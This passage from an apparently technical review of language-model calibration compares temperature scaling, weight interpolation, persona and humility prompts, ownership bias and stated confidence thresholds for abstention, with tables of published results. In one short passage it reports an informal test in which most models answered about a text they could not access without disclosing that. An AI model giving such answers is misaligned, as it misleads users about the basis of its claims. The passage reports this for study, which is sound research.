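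Leng and colleagues' finding that AUROC fell does not contradict this, because they measured stated confidence and used different models. Moon's comparison is also limited because three of the four model families used closely related preference data. The two versions of each model differ by a whole stage of training, so something other than β could have caused the change.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, looked for the source of the extra confidence by comparing the layers of pre-trained models with those of their fully post-trained versions. When both versions chose the same answer, their predictions stayed similar through the layers, but the post-trained version ended up more confident. When they chose different answers, their predictions split sharply at a middle layer.

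Luo and colleagues used the original model as a guide to fit one temperature for the later version, without labelled answers. This cut the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 10.8% to 2.9%. Fitting the temperature on labelled answers cut it to 1.5%.

### Interpolating between weights

An operator can also average the weights of two models instead of their logits, which produces a single model that runs at normal speed. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, averaged base models, which had only learned to continue text, with their aligned versions, which had received all later training. An equal mix does not correspond to doubling β, because the later training included more than preference training and averaging weights does not follow from the formula for the KL optimum.

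The table shows their results for Gemma-3 with 12 billion parameters. MMLU-Pro is a set of hard multiple-choice questions, IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions, and a higher score on ToxiGen means less toxic text.

| Share of aligned weights | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base model) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 50% | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
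| 90% | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 100% (aligned model) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

The equal mix was more accurate than either original model and had half the aligned model's expected calibration error (ECE). Most of the drop in ECE probably came from lower confidence. If the models were overconfident at every level, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so average confidence would have been about 93% in the aligned model and 71% in the equal mix. That fall would account for about 22 of the 27 points by which ECE dropped, and higher accuracy would account for the rest. Hu and colleagues did not report AUROC, so their results do not show whether the mix's confidence scores were better at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

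The equal mix also followed far fewer instructions than the aligned model, and its toxicity score was almost as bad as the base model's. A mix with 90% aligned weights kept nearly all of the instruction-following but lost more than half of the improvement in toxicity. This tradeoff varies between models. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a 90% mix reduced ECE on a set of reasoning tasks from 0.198 to 0.074, but its IFEval score dropped from 73% to 39%.

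When Hu and colleagues went beyond the aligned Gemma model by doubling the difference between the base and aligned weights, accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell to 11.6% and expected calibration error (ECE) rose to 0.672.

Temperature scaling is safer for an operator who only wants better probabilities for multiple-choice answers, because it doesn't change the model's behaviour. Interpolation makes more sense when the operator also wants different answers or more varied text, and can check the new model for safety.

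### Few experiments vary β and measure calibration

Researchers usually judge β by the quality of the model's replies. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised a model's peak quality rating from 357 to 1122, on a scale like the one used for chess players. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found that the best β depended on the reward model. With a low β, the model did better on a test scored by another AI model but worse at school mathematics. These results do not show how β affected the models' confidence.

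Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) provide one of the few direct tests in *Beyond Reverse KL*. They varied the strength and type of the penalty in DPO, a method that trains on people's choices without a separate reward model, and found that a stronger penalty limited the rise in ECE. They also proved that the divergence between two models limits how much their ECE can differ. A high β should therefore protect calibration if the reference is well calibrated. But this is only an upper limit, so a model can move far from its reference and still be well calibrated.

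Slocum and colleagues tested something close to a change in β. The KL penalty keeps the model near the reference and keeps its replies varied. They weighted these two effects separately and found that training with extra weight on variety reduced overconfidence on multiple-choice questions. At the optimum, the extra weight has the same effect as raising the temperature over whole replies, which for one-letter answers is the same as raising the sampling temperature.

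We can only infer the effect of λ on calibration from theory and from comparisons of models before and after preference training. Moon's results suggest that lowering λ from 1 towards 0 would reduce token confidence without changing AUROC much. Stated confidence might improve more, since Leng and colleagues found that its AUROC fell during training. Unlike temperature, mixing can also change which number a model is most likely to state. Suppose that on a hard question the trained model states "95" with probability 0.8 and "60" with probability 0.2, while the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. "60" becomes more likely than "95" when λ is below about 0.38.

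The effect on abstention depends on how the reward model scores "I don't know". Suppose the reference abstains 20% of the time and the reward favours answering by 1 point on every question. A model trained to the optimum at β = 1 would abstain 8% of the time. Mixing at λ = 0.5 would raise that to 13%, but the extra abstentions would fall equally on questions the model would get right and questions it would get wrong. If the reward model instead scored "I don't know" above a wrong answer and below a right one, lowering λ would weaken that useful distinction, and the operator should consider raising it.

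## System prompts and the wording of the request

An operator who cannot see a model's logits or weights can still change its instructions. The system prompt comes before the rest of the conversation, so it influences every token of the reply, including the answer, any hedges and any number the model gives as its confidence. An instruction can therefore change the tone of a reply, the answer, or when the model declines to answer.

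An instruction can raise some logits and lower others, and by different amounts on different questions. In the earlier temperature example, a model at T = 1 stated "95" with probability 0.9 when its answer was right and 0.6 when it was wrong, and otherwise stated "60". Suppose a request for caution adds 3 to the logit of "60" on every question. The probability of "95" falls to 0.31 for right answers and 0.07 for wrong ones, so "60" becomes more likely than "95" in both cases. No temperature could do this. Mean stated confidence drops by about 20 points, but AUROC falls only from 0.65 to 0.62.

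If the request added 3 only when the answer was wrong, AUROC would rise to 0.92. This would require the model's activations to contain some sign of the error, and the instruction to make the model use it.

### Ordinary wording can cause errors

Rewording a question can make a model fail on something it otherwise gets right. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HACK* on three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using short factual questions. For each model, they found questions it consistently answered correctly when asked directly. They then used other prompts with the same meaning, none designed to trick the model, and collected the new errors.

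To check that the models had the knowledge, the researchers used activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's internal activations. Steering removed up to 22% of the errors on questions the models had answered correctly before, but less than 8% of the errors on questions they had consistently got wrong.

The models made some errors on familiar questions with high certainty. These confident errors occurred at rates of 9% to 43% and persisted across prompts more than other errors did. A prompt that causes them harms discrimination, because wrong answers then have the high confidence that should mark right ones, and a confidence cut-off would not filter them out. Simhi and colleagues also found that methods for reducing errors could do well on average and still fail on the confident ones.

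### Personas

A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a particular kind of person. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, gave personas to Llama 3 (70 billion parameters), Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models stated higher confidence as an "expert" than as a "layman" or a randomly chosen person, though their accuracy was similar. Their stated confidence also followed demographic stereotypes. It was higher for an Asian persona than for personas of other races, lower for a female persona than for personas of other genders, and highest for middle-aged personas.

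Personas shift stated confidence up or down without a matching change in accuracy. The averages do not show whether personas also change which answers get the highest confidence.

Expert personas have had mixed effects on accuracy. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that every version of the persona lowered accuracy on MMLU exam questions, and that the shortest version lowered it least. In *Principled Personas* (2025), expert personas helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the persona, but irrelevant details about the persona often hurt performance. Telling a model that it is an expert therefore seems to raise its confidence more reliably than its accuracy.

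Personality traits are no easier to use. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) tested them on models that judged the relevance of documents, and found that the traits shifted the balance between overconfidence and underconfidence differently from model to model.

### What a request for humility costs

The simplest way to ask a model for humility is to tell it that it may say "I don't know". In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the correct answers that models withheld when given such a prompt. They used PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about obscure subjects. Whenever a model abstained, it also had to give its best guess, which showed whether the withheld answer was correct.

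The table gives the number of answers shown per 100 questions, first with a plain request for an answer and then with permission to abstain. The last two columns give the percentages of right answers kept and wrong answers withheld under the second prompt.

| Model | Plain request | "I don't know" allowed | Right answers kept | Wrong answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 45 right, 52 wrong | 23 right, 6 wrong | 47% | 88% |
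| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56 right, 44 wrong | 48 right, 23 wrong | 84% | 47% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 31 right, 66 wrong | almost none | 1% | 100% |

If a model abstained at random, the last two columns would add up to about 100%. They add up to 135% for GPT-5 mini and 131% for Gemini, so these two models did abstain more often on questions they would have got wrong. Llama abstained on practically everything. (The paper's appendix lists the identifier of a different model, GPT-5.5, next to the name GPT-5 mini, so it is unclear which of them produced the first row.)

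For Gemini, the prompt allowing it to abstain worked much like a cut-off on stated confidence. With the prompt, 32.5% of the answers it gave were wrong. When Zong and colleagues instead kept the same share of answers by choosing those with the highest stated confidence, 33.0% were wrong. Permission to abstain seems to have changed how many questions Gemini answered without making it better at identifying its errors.

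A more elaborate appeal to humility did slightly better. Zong and colleagues wrote five principles about honesty, humility, evidence, responsibility and clarity, and added them to a prompt that already asked for a confidence level and stated payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Adding the principles reduced GPT-5 mini's wrong answers from about 29 to 20 per 100 questions, and its right answers from about 39 to 36.

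That is a good trade for many uses, but the model may not have become better at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. The results for all the payoffs and principles the researchers tried on this model lay close to a single curve, on which the model made fewer errors among its remaining answers as it abstained more. The principles may only have moved the model along that curve.

An instruction to abstain can also work very well when the prompt is supposed to contain the evidence. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), the instruction eliminated unsupported answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but it also made them decline 10% of the questions they could have answered. The older GPT-3.5-turbo followed the instruction less reliably, answering 38 of 100 questions that came without any evidence.

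Newer models do not always respond to a general request for humility. *Doctor Fry's test*, an informal experiment on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked leading models about a text they could not access. Adding a request for "epistemic humility" and no unsubstantiated claims led only one model to disclose that it lacked access. The others gave much the same answers as before. The experiment used a single prompt, so it is weak evidence of how often such requests fail.

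### Doubt, praise and confident wording

Lathkar (2026), in *Anchored Confabulation*, tested a humility prompt on 160 questions that each required three linked facts. Software estimated how confident each answer sounded from its hedges and its use of specific names. Lathkar then used AUROC to measure how well confident wording predicted that a system with more elaborate retrieval would give a better answer. A score above 0.5 is bad here because it means the model sounds surer where its answer is worse.

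Claude Sonnet scored 0.656 when the prompt supplied one of the three facts. GPT-4o scored 0.538 when the prompt pointed out the missing facts and asked for genuine uncertainty about them. Because these scores come from different models, the gap between them can't be attributed to the prompt alone. The paper also reports a score of 0.564 for GPT-4o, apparently without the humility prompt, which would make the drop within that model only 0.026. With 160 questions, chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. A drop to 0.5 would stop the wording from misleading readers, but it would not make confident wording a sign of a right answer.

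Parrilla (2026), in *Study of Output and Behavior of LLMs Using Confidence Framing*, compared praise, authoritative roles and expressions of doubt in 1,080 trials on six models. Confident framings made replies more assertive. They reduced factual reliability and calibration in the larger proprietary models but improved calibration in small models. The trials covered four subject areas, so each model had only about 45 trials per subject, divided among the framings.

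Expressions of doubt raised the refusal rate on cybersecurity tasks from 43.3% to 71.1%. Parrilla attributes this to the models' safety training. Such refusals don't show whether a model could have answered correctly, and an operator who counted them as abstentions would overestimate how much uncertainty the prompt had brought out.

### Asking under several framings

In *SteerConf*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) ask a model each question five times, with instructions that range from very cautious to very confident, and each time the model answers and states its confidence. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reproduces the instructions. The cautious one warns against giving a wrong answer with high confidence, and the confident one warns against giving a right answer with low confidence. The very cautious version also tells the model to "tend to give low confidence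 on almost all of the answers", and the very confident version does the reverse.

The very cautious instruction calls for a uniform shift in confidence, but in one case it also improved discrimination. When GPT-3.5 counted objects under a neutral prompt, it stated 100% confidence in answers that were right only half the time, and its AUROC was about 0.50. Under the very cautious prompt, answers given 100% confidence were right about 90% of the time, and those given 10% were right about 10% of the time. The neutral prompt had produced nearly all its scores at the top of the scale, so right and wrong answers tied. Lowering the scores probably revealed differences that these ties had hidden.

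*SteerConf* combines the five replies into one score:

c = μ · κ_ans · κ_conf, where κ_conf = 1 / (1 + σ/μ)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the five stated confidences, and κ_ans is the share of replies that give the most common answer. Suppose a model states 40%, 60%, 80%, 90% and 100%, and four of its five answers agree. The mean is 74%, κ_ans is 0.8 and κ_conf is 0.77, so the combined score is 46%. If it states 85%, 90%, 90%, 95% and 100% and all the answers agree, the score is 87%. A model whose confidence drops easily when the tone changes therefore gets a much lower score.

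Asking five times would help even without the framings, because agreement between repeated answers is informative. Zhou and colleagues compared *SteerConf* with a method that repeats one neutral prompt five times. The table shows average AUROC over five sets of questions, with models that reasoned step by step.

| Model | One neutral prompt | Same prompt five times | *SteerConf* |
|---|---|---|---|
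| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The framings accounted for little of GPT-3.5's improvement but about half of Llama's. On school mathematics, GPT-3.5 did better with plain repetition (0.93) than with the framings (0.86).

Neither κ_ans nor κ_conf can exceed 1, so the combined score can never be higher than the average stated confidence. This improves calibration when a model is overconfident. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5's average ECE fell from 41.8 to 20.7 percentage points. But Llama 3's ECE on business ethics rose from 15.0 to 26.5. *SteerConf* does improve discrimination, but it also lowers confidence in general, sometimes too much. The experiments used only GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3, which are now old models.

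### Matching words to inner certainty

Operators who want a model to be humble usually ask it to hedge more. They can instead ask it to hedge only where it is unsure, which is the goal Yona and colleagues proposed. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 16 models did this on ten sets of questions.

They split each reply into separate claims. A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated how decisive the wording of each claim was, from 0 to 1. To estimate the first model's internal certainty, the researchers sampled 20 more replies to the same question and checked what share of them supported the claim. A reply with N claims then received the faithfulness score

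F = 1 − (1/N) Σₙ |decisivenessₙ − certaintyₙ|

Suppose a reply makes one claim with decisiveness 1.0 and certainty 0.9, and another with decisiveness 0.9 and certainty 0.3. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.6, so the reply scores 0.65, whether or not the claims are true.

Liu and colleagues scored models on each set of questions by giving every level of certainty equal weight, so a model that always sounds completely sure scores 0.5. Without a request to express uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, and many of their replies contained no hedges. A plain request raised scores by up to 0.2, and its exact wording hardly mattered. Even with the best plain request for each set of questions, the models averaged only 0.50 to 0.62.

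The researchers then tried 12 more elaborate strategies, including worked examples, personas, promised rewards and permission to use filler words. The best added about 0.08 to a model's average. None helped in every case, and assigning personality traits to Gemini 2.0 Flash made it less faithful.

*MetaFaith* uses system prompts, written by GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that draw on metacognition, the awareness of one's own thinking. They describe the model as highly sensitive to its own certainty and give examples of hedged language. Averaged over all the questions, the prompts improved faithfulness by up to 0.24 over a plain request, and accuracy stayed about the same.

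To find out whether the talk of metacognition mattered, Liu and colleagues removed it and kept only the advice on hedging. These are the results on PopQA, with prompts that GPT-4o wrote:

| Model | Plain request | Advice on hedging only | Hedging and metacognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
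| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The metacognitive part helped in every model, but for three of the four, most of the improvement came from the advice on hedging.

The scores are hard to interpret because a model can score well without matching its wording to its certainty. Suppose a model words every claim with a decisiveness of 0.5. If its certainty is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the two is 0.25, and the model scores 0.75. No score in the table is higher than that. A prompt could therefore produce these scores by making the model hedge every claim halfway, which would change its style without helping readers tell solid claims from shaky ones. A correlation between decisiveness and certainty would distinguish uniform hedging from wording that tracks certainty. With the plain requests, this correlation was weak in most models.

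Human judges preferred replies written with the *MetaFaith* prompts to those from a plain request 83% of the time. This is evidence that the prompts make replies more helpful, but it doesn't show that the replies hedge the right claims.

Prompts meant to improve calibration against correctness can make the wording less faithful. One such prompt, which guides the model through relevant facts and reflection before it states its confidence, lowered GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.21.

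### Who appears to have written the answer

Text markers in a chat show which turns belong to the user and which to the model. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on whether it appears in the user's turn or the model's. They placed the options from MMLU multiple-choice questions, one at a time, in either the model's previous reply or the user's message. They then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct, using P(True), a percentage or a scale of seven verbal labels.

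Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. The table shows the difference between the two placements in percentage points.

| | P(True) | Percentage | Verbal label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra confidence, average of six open models | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| Extra ECE, average of six open models | 9.8 | 17.9 | 26.1 |
| Extra confidence, GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |
| Extra ECE, GPT-5.2 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 11.3 |

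The researchers call this ownership bias. It also appeared in school mathematics, questions about common misconceptions and questions without listed options, though the average gaps were mostly smaller. The gap varied widely between models. When stating a percentage for the MMLU options, the larger Qwen3 model was 35 points more confident in its "own" answers, while the larger Llama model was less than 2 points more so.

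Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would produce the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had a reason to give. In the multiple-choice test, it often had no such reason, because the researchers inserted all four options, including ones the model would never have picked. The wording may also have contributed, since the researchers asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, at least when they asked for a percentage.

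An operator can use this effect by letting the model answer normally, then getting the confidence estimate from a new conversation in which the user's message contains both the question and the answer. This changes the confidence estimate without changing the reply that users see.

Most of the improvement appears to be a uniform drop in confidence. For percentages and verbal labels, moving the answer to the user's turn lowered ECE by almost exactly as much as it lowered confidence, which is what a uniform drop would do in an overconfident model. The models were overconfident in both cases. Only one of the four options can be right, so the confidences for a question should add up to 100%, but they added up to between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own and between 135% and 243% when they appeared in the user's turn.

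Presenting answers as the user's may also improve discrimination. The models gave one group of wrong answers almost no confidence when the user seemed to have written them, but up to 60% when they appeared as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not report AUROC, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

Xu and colleagues showed a model ten questions and asked how many it could answer correctly, without asking for the answers. The model then answered the questions in a separate prompt. On PhD-level chemistry questions, where GPT-4o got only about a third right, its ECE was 16.1 percentage points with this method, compared with 48.5 when it gave an answer and a confidence together. Its estimates also followed the difficulty of the questions more closely.

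Llama 3 and Claude 3 Sonnet mostly just became less confident, which worsened their calibration on easy questions. In college biology, where Llama was right 90% of the time, its ECE rose from 1.4 to 17.1 points. The method also produces a single number for ten questions, so an operator cannot use it to decide which of the ten answers to withhold.

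## Confidence thresholds stated in the prompt

An operator can write a confidence threshold into the prompt, for instance by asking the model to answer only when it is more than 75% confident. This specifies how sure the model has to be before it answers, which a request for humility doesn't. No outside software enforces the threshold, so the model has to estimate its own confidence, compare it with the number and act on the result.

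The right number depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A model that is right with probability p can expect

p − (1 − p) · L

points from answering. This is above zero when p is greater than L / (1 + L). If t is that break-even probability, then L = t / (1 − t), which is the penalty an operator should set to make t the right threshold.

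At t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 9 points at t = 0.9 and 99 points at t = 0.99.

Rewarding abstention can produce the same threshold. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, abstaining scores t and a wrong answer scores 0. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p, so answering is better than abstaining when p exceeds t. With a reward a for abstaining and a penalty L for errors, the break-even probability is (a + L) / (1 + L). A reward of 0.5 with no penalty and a penalty of 1 with no reward both give a threshold of 0.5, so a model that maximised its expected score would abstain on the same questions under either scheme.

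A model can follow the rule perfectly and still score badly. If its confidence is 95% but it is right only 70% of the time, it will answer at t = 0.75 and lose an average of 0.2 points per question. A stated threshold also can't improve discrimination, because at best it moves the cut-off along the model's existing confidence ranking.

### Open rubrics

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that language models guess partly because tests reward guessing. Most of the popular benchmarks it examines give no credit for abstaining and no penalty for errors, which amounts to L = 0 and makes a guess worthwhile at any chance of success. The paper gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them, with an error rate above three quarters, and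 still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained more and made far fewer errors.

Penalties for errors are an old idea, but evaluators usually apply them after the model has replied, so the model can't adapt to them. A general policy isn't enough either. OpenAI's Model Spec of December 2025 ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but this ranking is compatible with any confidence threshold between 0 and 1. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which state the scoring rule next to the question.

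*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the first version of the *Nature* article, expressed the rule as penalty points. It paired a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3, as Moon points out. The *Nature* article mainly uses the reward form, which the researchers consider easier to understand. In this form, the prompt instructs the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below 75%, and states that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer. At a threshold of 0, the prompt forbids abstaining.

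The researchers tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. They also tested a consistency check, in which the model answers twice, judges whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows average scores per question when the penalty for an error is 1 point, which corresponds to t = 0.5.

| Model | Plain question | Plain question and consistency check | Stated threshold of 0.5 | Stated threshold and consistency check |
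|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the threshold helped every model. The consistency check without a stated threshold helped three of them at least as much and Grok 4 almost as much.

The experiment was meant to show what different scoring rules encourage. On plain questions, the check lowered accuracy, for example from 49% to 42% in GPT-5, so a developer who cares only about accuracy would reject it. Under open rubrics, the check raised the score at every nonzero penalty. The score also rose at a penalty of zero, but there the researchers replaced the check with a prompt to pick the better of two answers.

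Claude Opus 4.5 can respond sensibly to such an instruction. On plain questions, it answered 37% correctly and 30% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. When the rubric forbade abstaining, its accuracy rose to 46%. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on about 27% of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 55% of those it had chosen to answer.

At stricter thresholds the models abstained more, but not nearly enough. According to figures from the article that Moon quotes, all four scored between −0.05 and −0.31 at t = 0.75 and between −1.01 and −1.50 at t = 0.9 without the consistency check. A model that always abstained would have scored 0. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.46, −0.05 and −1.50 at the three thresholds above zero. A model that at all three thresholds got 68% of questions right and 24% wrong would score 0.44, −0.04 and −1.48, so Gemini may have adjusted its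 behaviour very little.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold. Good behaviour under an open rubric might therefore not carry over to ordinary conversations.

### GPT-4o responds to the threshold but doesn't match it

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) directly measured how a model weighs the threshold against its own confidence, which total scores don't show. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. The prompt told the model to pick an answer, silently rate its chance of being right from 0 to 100, and print the number of its answer only if the rating was above T%. Otherwise it was to print "5", which meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. They varied T from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

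They had already measured each model's confidence on the same questions, with no threshold and no option to abstain. They used the token confidence of the chosen answer after temperature scaling. GPT-4o's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.90.

GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that predicts the chance of abstaining from the threshold, the model's confidence and the difficulty of the question. Setting that chance to one half gives the threshold at which the model is as likely to answer as to abstain. For GPT-4o with a confidence of C%, this is roughly

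T₅₀ = 1.80 · C − 97.6

If a model followed the instruction exactly, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain (T₅₀) would equal its confidence (C). GPT-4o instead weighted its confidence 1.8 times as heavily as the threshold and had a strong bias towards abstaining. At 80% confidence, its T₅₀ was about 46%, so at a threshold of 60% it would usually abstain when it should answer. Below about 54% confidence, it tended to abstain even at a threshold of zero.

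Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of these questions at a threshold of 10%. Even a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a well-calibrated model following the rule would have answered every question.

GPT-4o's decisions also changed gradually. According to the fitted formula, the threshold would have to rise by 86 points to move the chance of abstaining from 20% to 80% at a fixed level of confidence. In a model that followed the rule strictly, the switch would be immediate. The other models had different biases:

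| Model | Weight on own confidence, relative to the threshold | Threshold at which the model is indifferent at 80% confidence | Rise in threshold needed to move abstention from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | 46% | 86 points |
| DeepSeek (671 billion parameters) | 1.05 | 76% | 109 points |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | 0.66 | 54% | 46 points |

DeepSeek's response was so gradual that even the full range from 0 to 100 would not produce the change in the last column, although the first two columns suggest that it nearly followed the stated thresholds. The indifference points also leave out the effect of question difficulty, which was negligible for GPT-4o but not for the others. For a question of average difficulty, the same formula gives DeepSeek an indifference point of about 96%, which would make it too ready to answer.

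Gemma's figures depend on a carefully chosen prompt. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only about a third above that. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. They kept the paraphrase with which Gemma always abstained at that threshold. Gemma can therefore respond to a threshold, but an operator who writes a single prompt can't assume it will.

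Each 10-point increase in the threshold raised the accuracy of the answers GPT-4o did give by about 1.1 percentage points. The confidence measured beforehand still predicted abstention at every threshold, so Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the instruction mostly changes the decision to answer or abstain rather than the underlying confidence. Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for token confidence, although it was worse than token confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

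Token confidence measured under the threshold prompt itself, however, already reflected the instruction, so also knowing the threshold added little information about whether GPT-4o would abstain. An operator who wants to estimate how likely an answer is to be right should therefore measure token confidence with a prompt that doesn't contain a threshold.

### Small open models respond to the wording instead

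Moon found almost no response to the threshold in 12 open checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training). The checkpoints had 3 to 8 billion parameters and came from the four model families in Moon's comparison of preference training. Moon tested them on short-answer questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, using Kalai and colleagues' wording for the threshold. Some runs added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain".

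At t = 0.75, that line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. But raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 with the line in place lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 points, so the models became slightly more willing to answer when the rule became stricter. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the models abstained and includes some larger models that Moon tested separately.

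| Model | Rule only, t = 0.5 | Rule only, t = 0.9 | "I abstain" line, no rule | Line and rule, t = 0.5 | Line and rule, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 checkpoints | 24 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters) | 80 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 (8 billion) | 8 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 53 | 59 | 53 | 88 | 92 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 17 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 41 |
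| OLMo 3.1 (32 billion) | 66 | 66 | 57 | 79 | 80 |

The extra line both told the models how to abstain and restricted the form of their replies. The effect probably came from telling them how to abstain. When Moon instead asked the models to keep their replies to a few words, abstention fell to 9% at t = 0.75. When the prompt allowed them to say "I don't know" but gave no threshold, abstention rose to 55%.

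The 91% alone could mislead an operator into thinking that the models were respecting a strict threshold. A good score doesn't prove that they were, either. With the rule alone, a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 scored 0.33 points per question at t = 0.75, well above the zero it would get by always abstaining. Yet it abstained slightly less often at the stricter threshold of t = 0.9 (37%) than at t = 0.5 (40%).

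Even counting abstentions is difficult. Many replies avoided the question without an explicit abstention in the first sentence, especially in the OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 families. Moon's main grader, another language model, counted these as abstentions, but a program that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know" missed them.

### Checking whether decisions are consistent

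Moon tested whether a model applies the threshold t to a fixed belief about its chance of being right. The test doesn't require observing that belief, which researchers can't do. A model that believes it has a 60% chance should answer at t = 0.5 and abstain at 0.75, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. Any fixed belief produces at most one switch from answering to abstaining as t rises, so a model that abstains at 0.75 and then answers the same question at 0.9 isn't applying the threshold to a fixed belief.

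With the rule alone, decisions broke this pattern on an average of 13.5% of questions. The rate ranged from 1.4% to 40.1% and was highest for the fully trained OLMo 3. These figures only approximate failure rates, because mentioning a threshold might change the model's belief, and small changes in wording can tip a close decision. Passing the test doesn't prove compliance either, since a model that always abstains would pass.

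This is roughly what happened when Moon added the "I abstain" line. Only 2% of questions broke the pattern, because the models abstained on nearly everything. OLMo 3's behaviour would be consistent if its confidence were really below 50% on 483 of the 500 questions. In a separate prompt, however, it stated at least 90% confidence in 93% of its answers. With the rule alone at t = 0.75, it declined to answer about 65% of the questions on which its stated confidence was above the threshold. Tulu 3's decisions agreed with its stated confidence 96% of the time, but only because it almost always stated high confidence and answered.

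### Supplying the probability

A model might ignore the threshold because it can't estimate its chance of being right. To test this, Moon supplied the estimate. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a stated probability that the answer was correct (for example, 70%), and the scoring rule. The model then had to either give the answer or abstain. At 70%, it should give the answer when t = 0.5 and abstain when t = 0.9.

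Moon compared two groups of cases by how much the change in the threshold t affected the model's probability of giving the answer. In one group, the supplied probability was between 60% and 85%, so the rule required a different decision at each threshold. In the other, it was 20%, 40% or 95%, so the right decision stayed the same. The difference between the two effects is 1 for a model that follows the rule and 0 for one that ignores the threshold.

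The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. A model whose decisions change fairly gradually scores only 0.22 on this measure, even if the changes are centred on the right thresholds. But OLMo 3's thresholds were also wrong. As t rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the supplied probability at which it was indifferent rose only from 55% to 68%.

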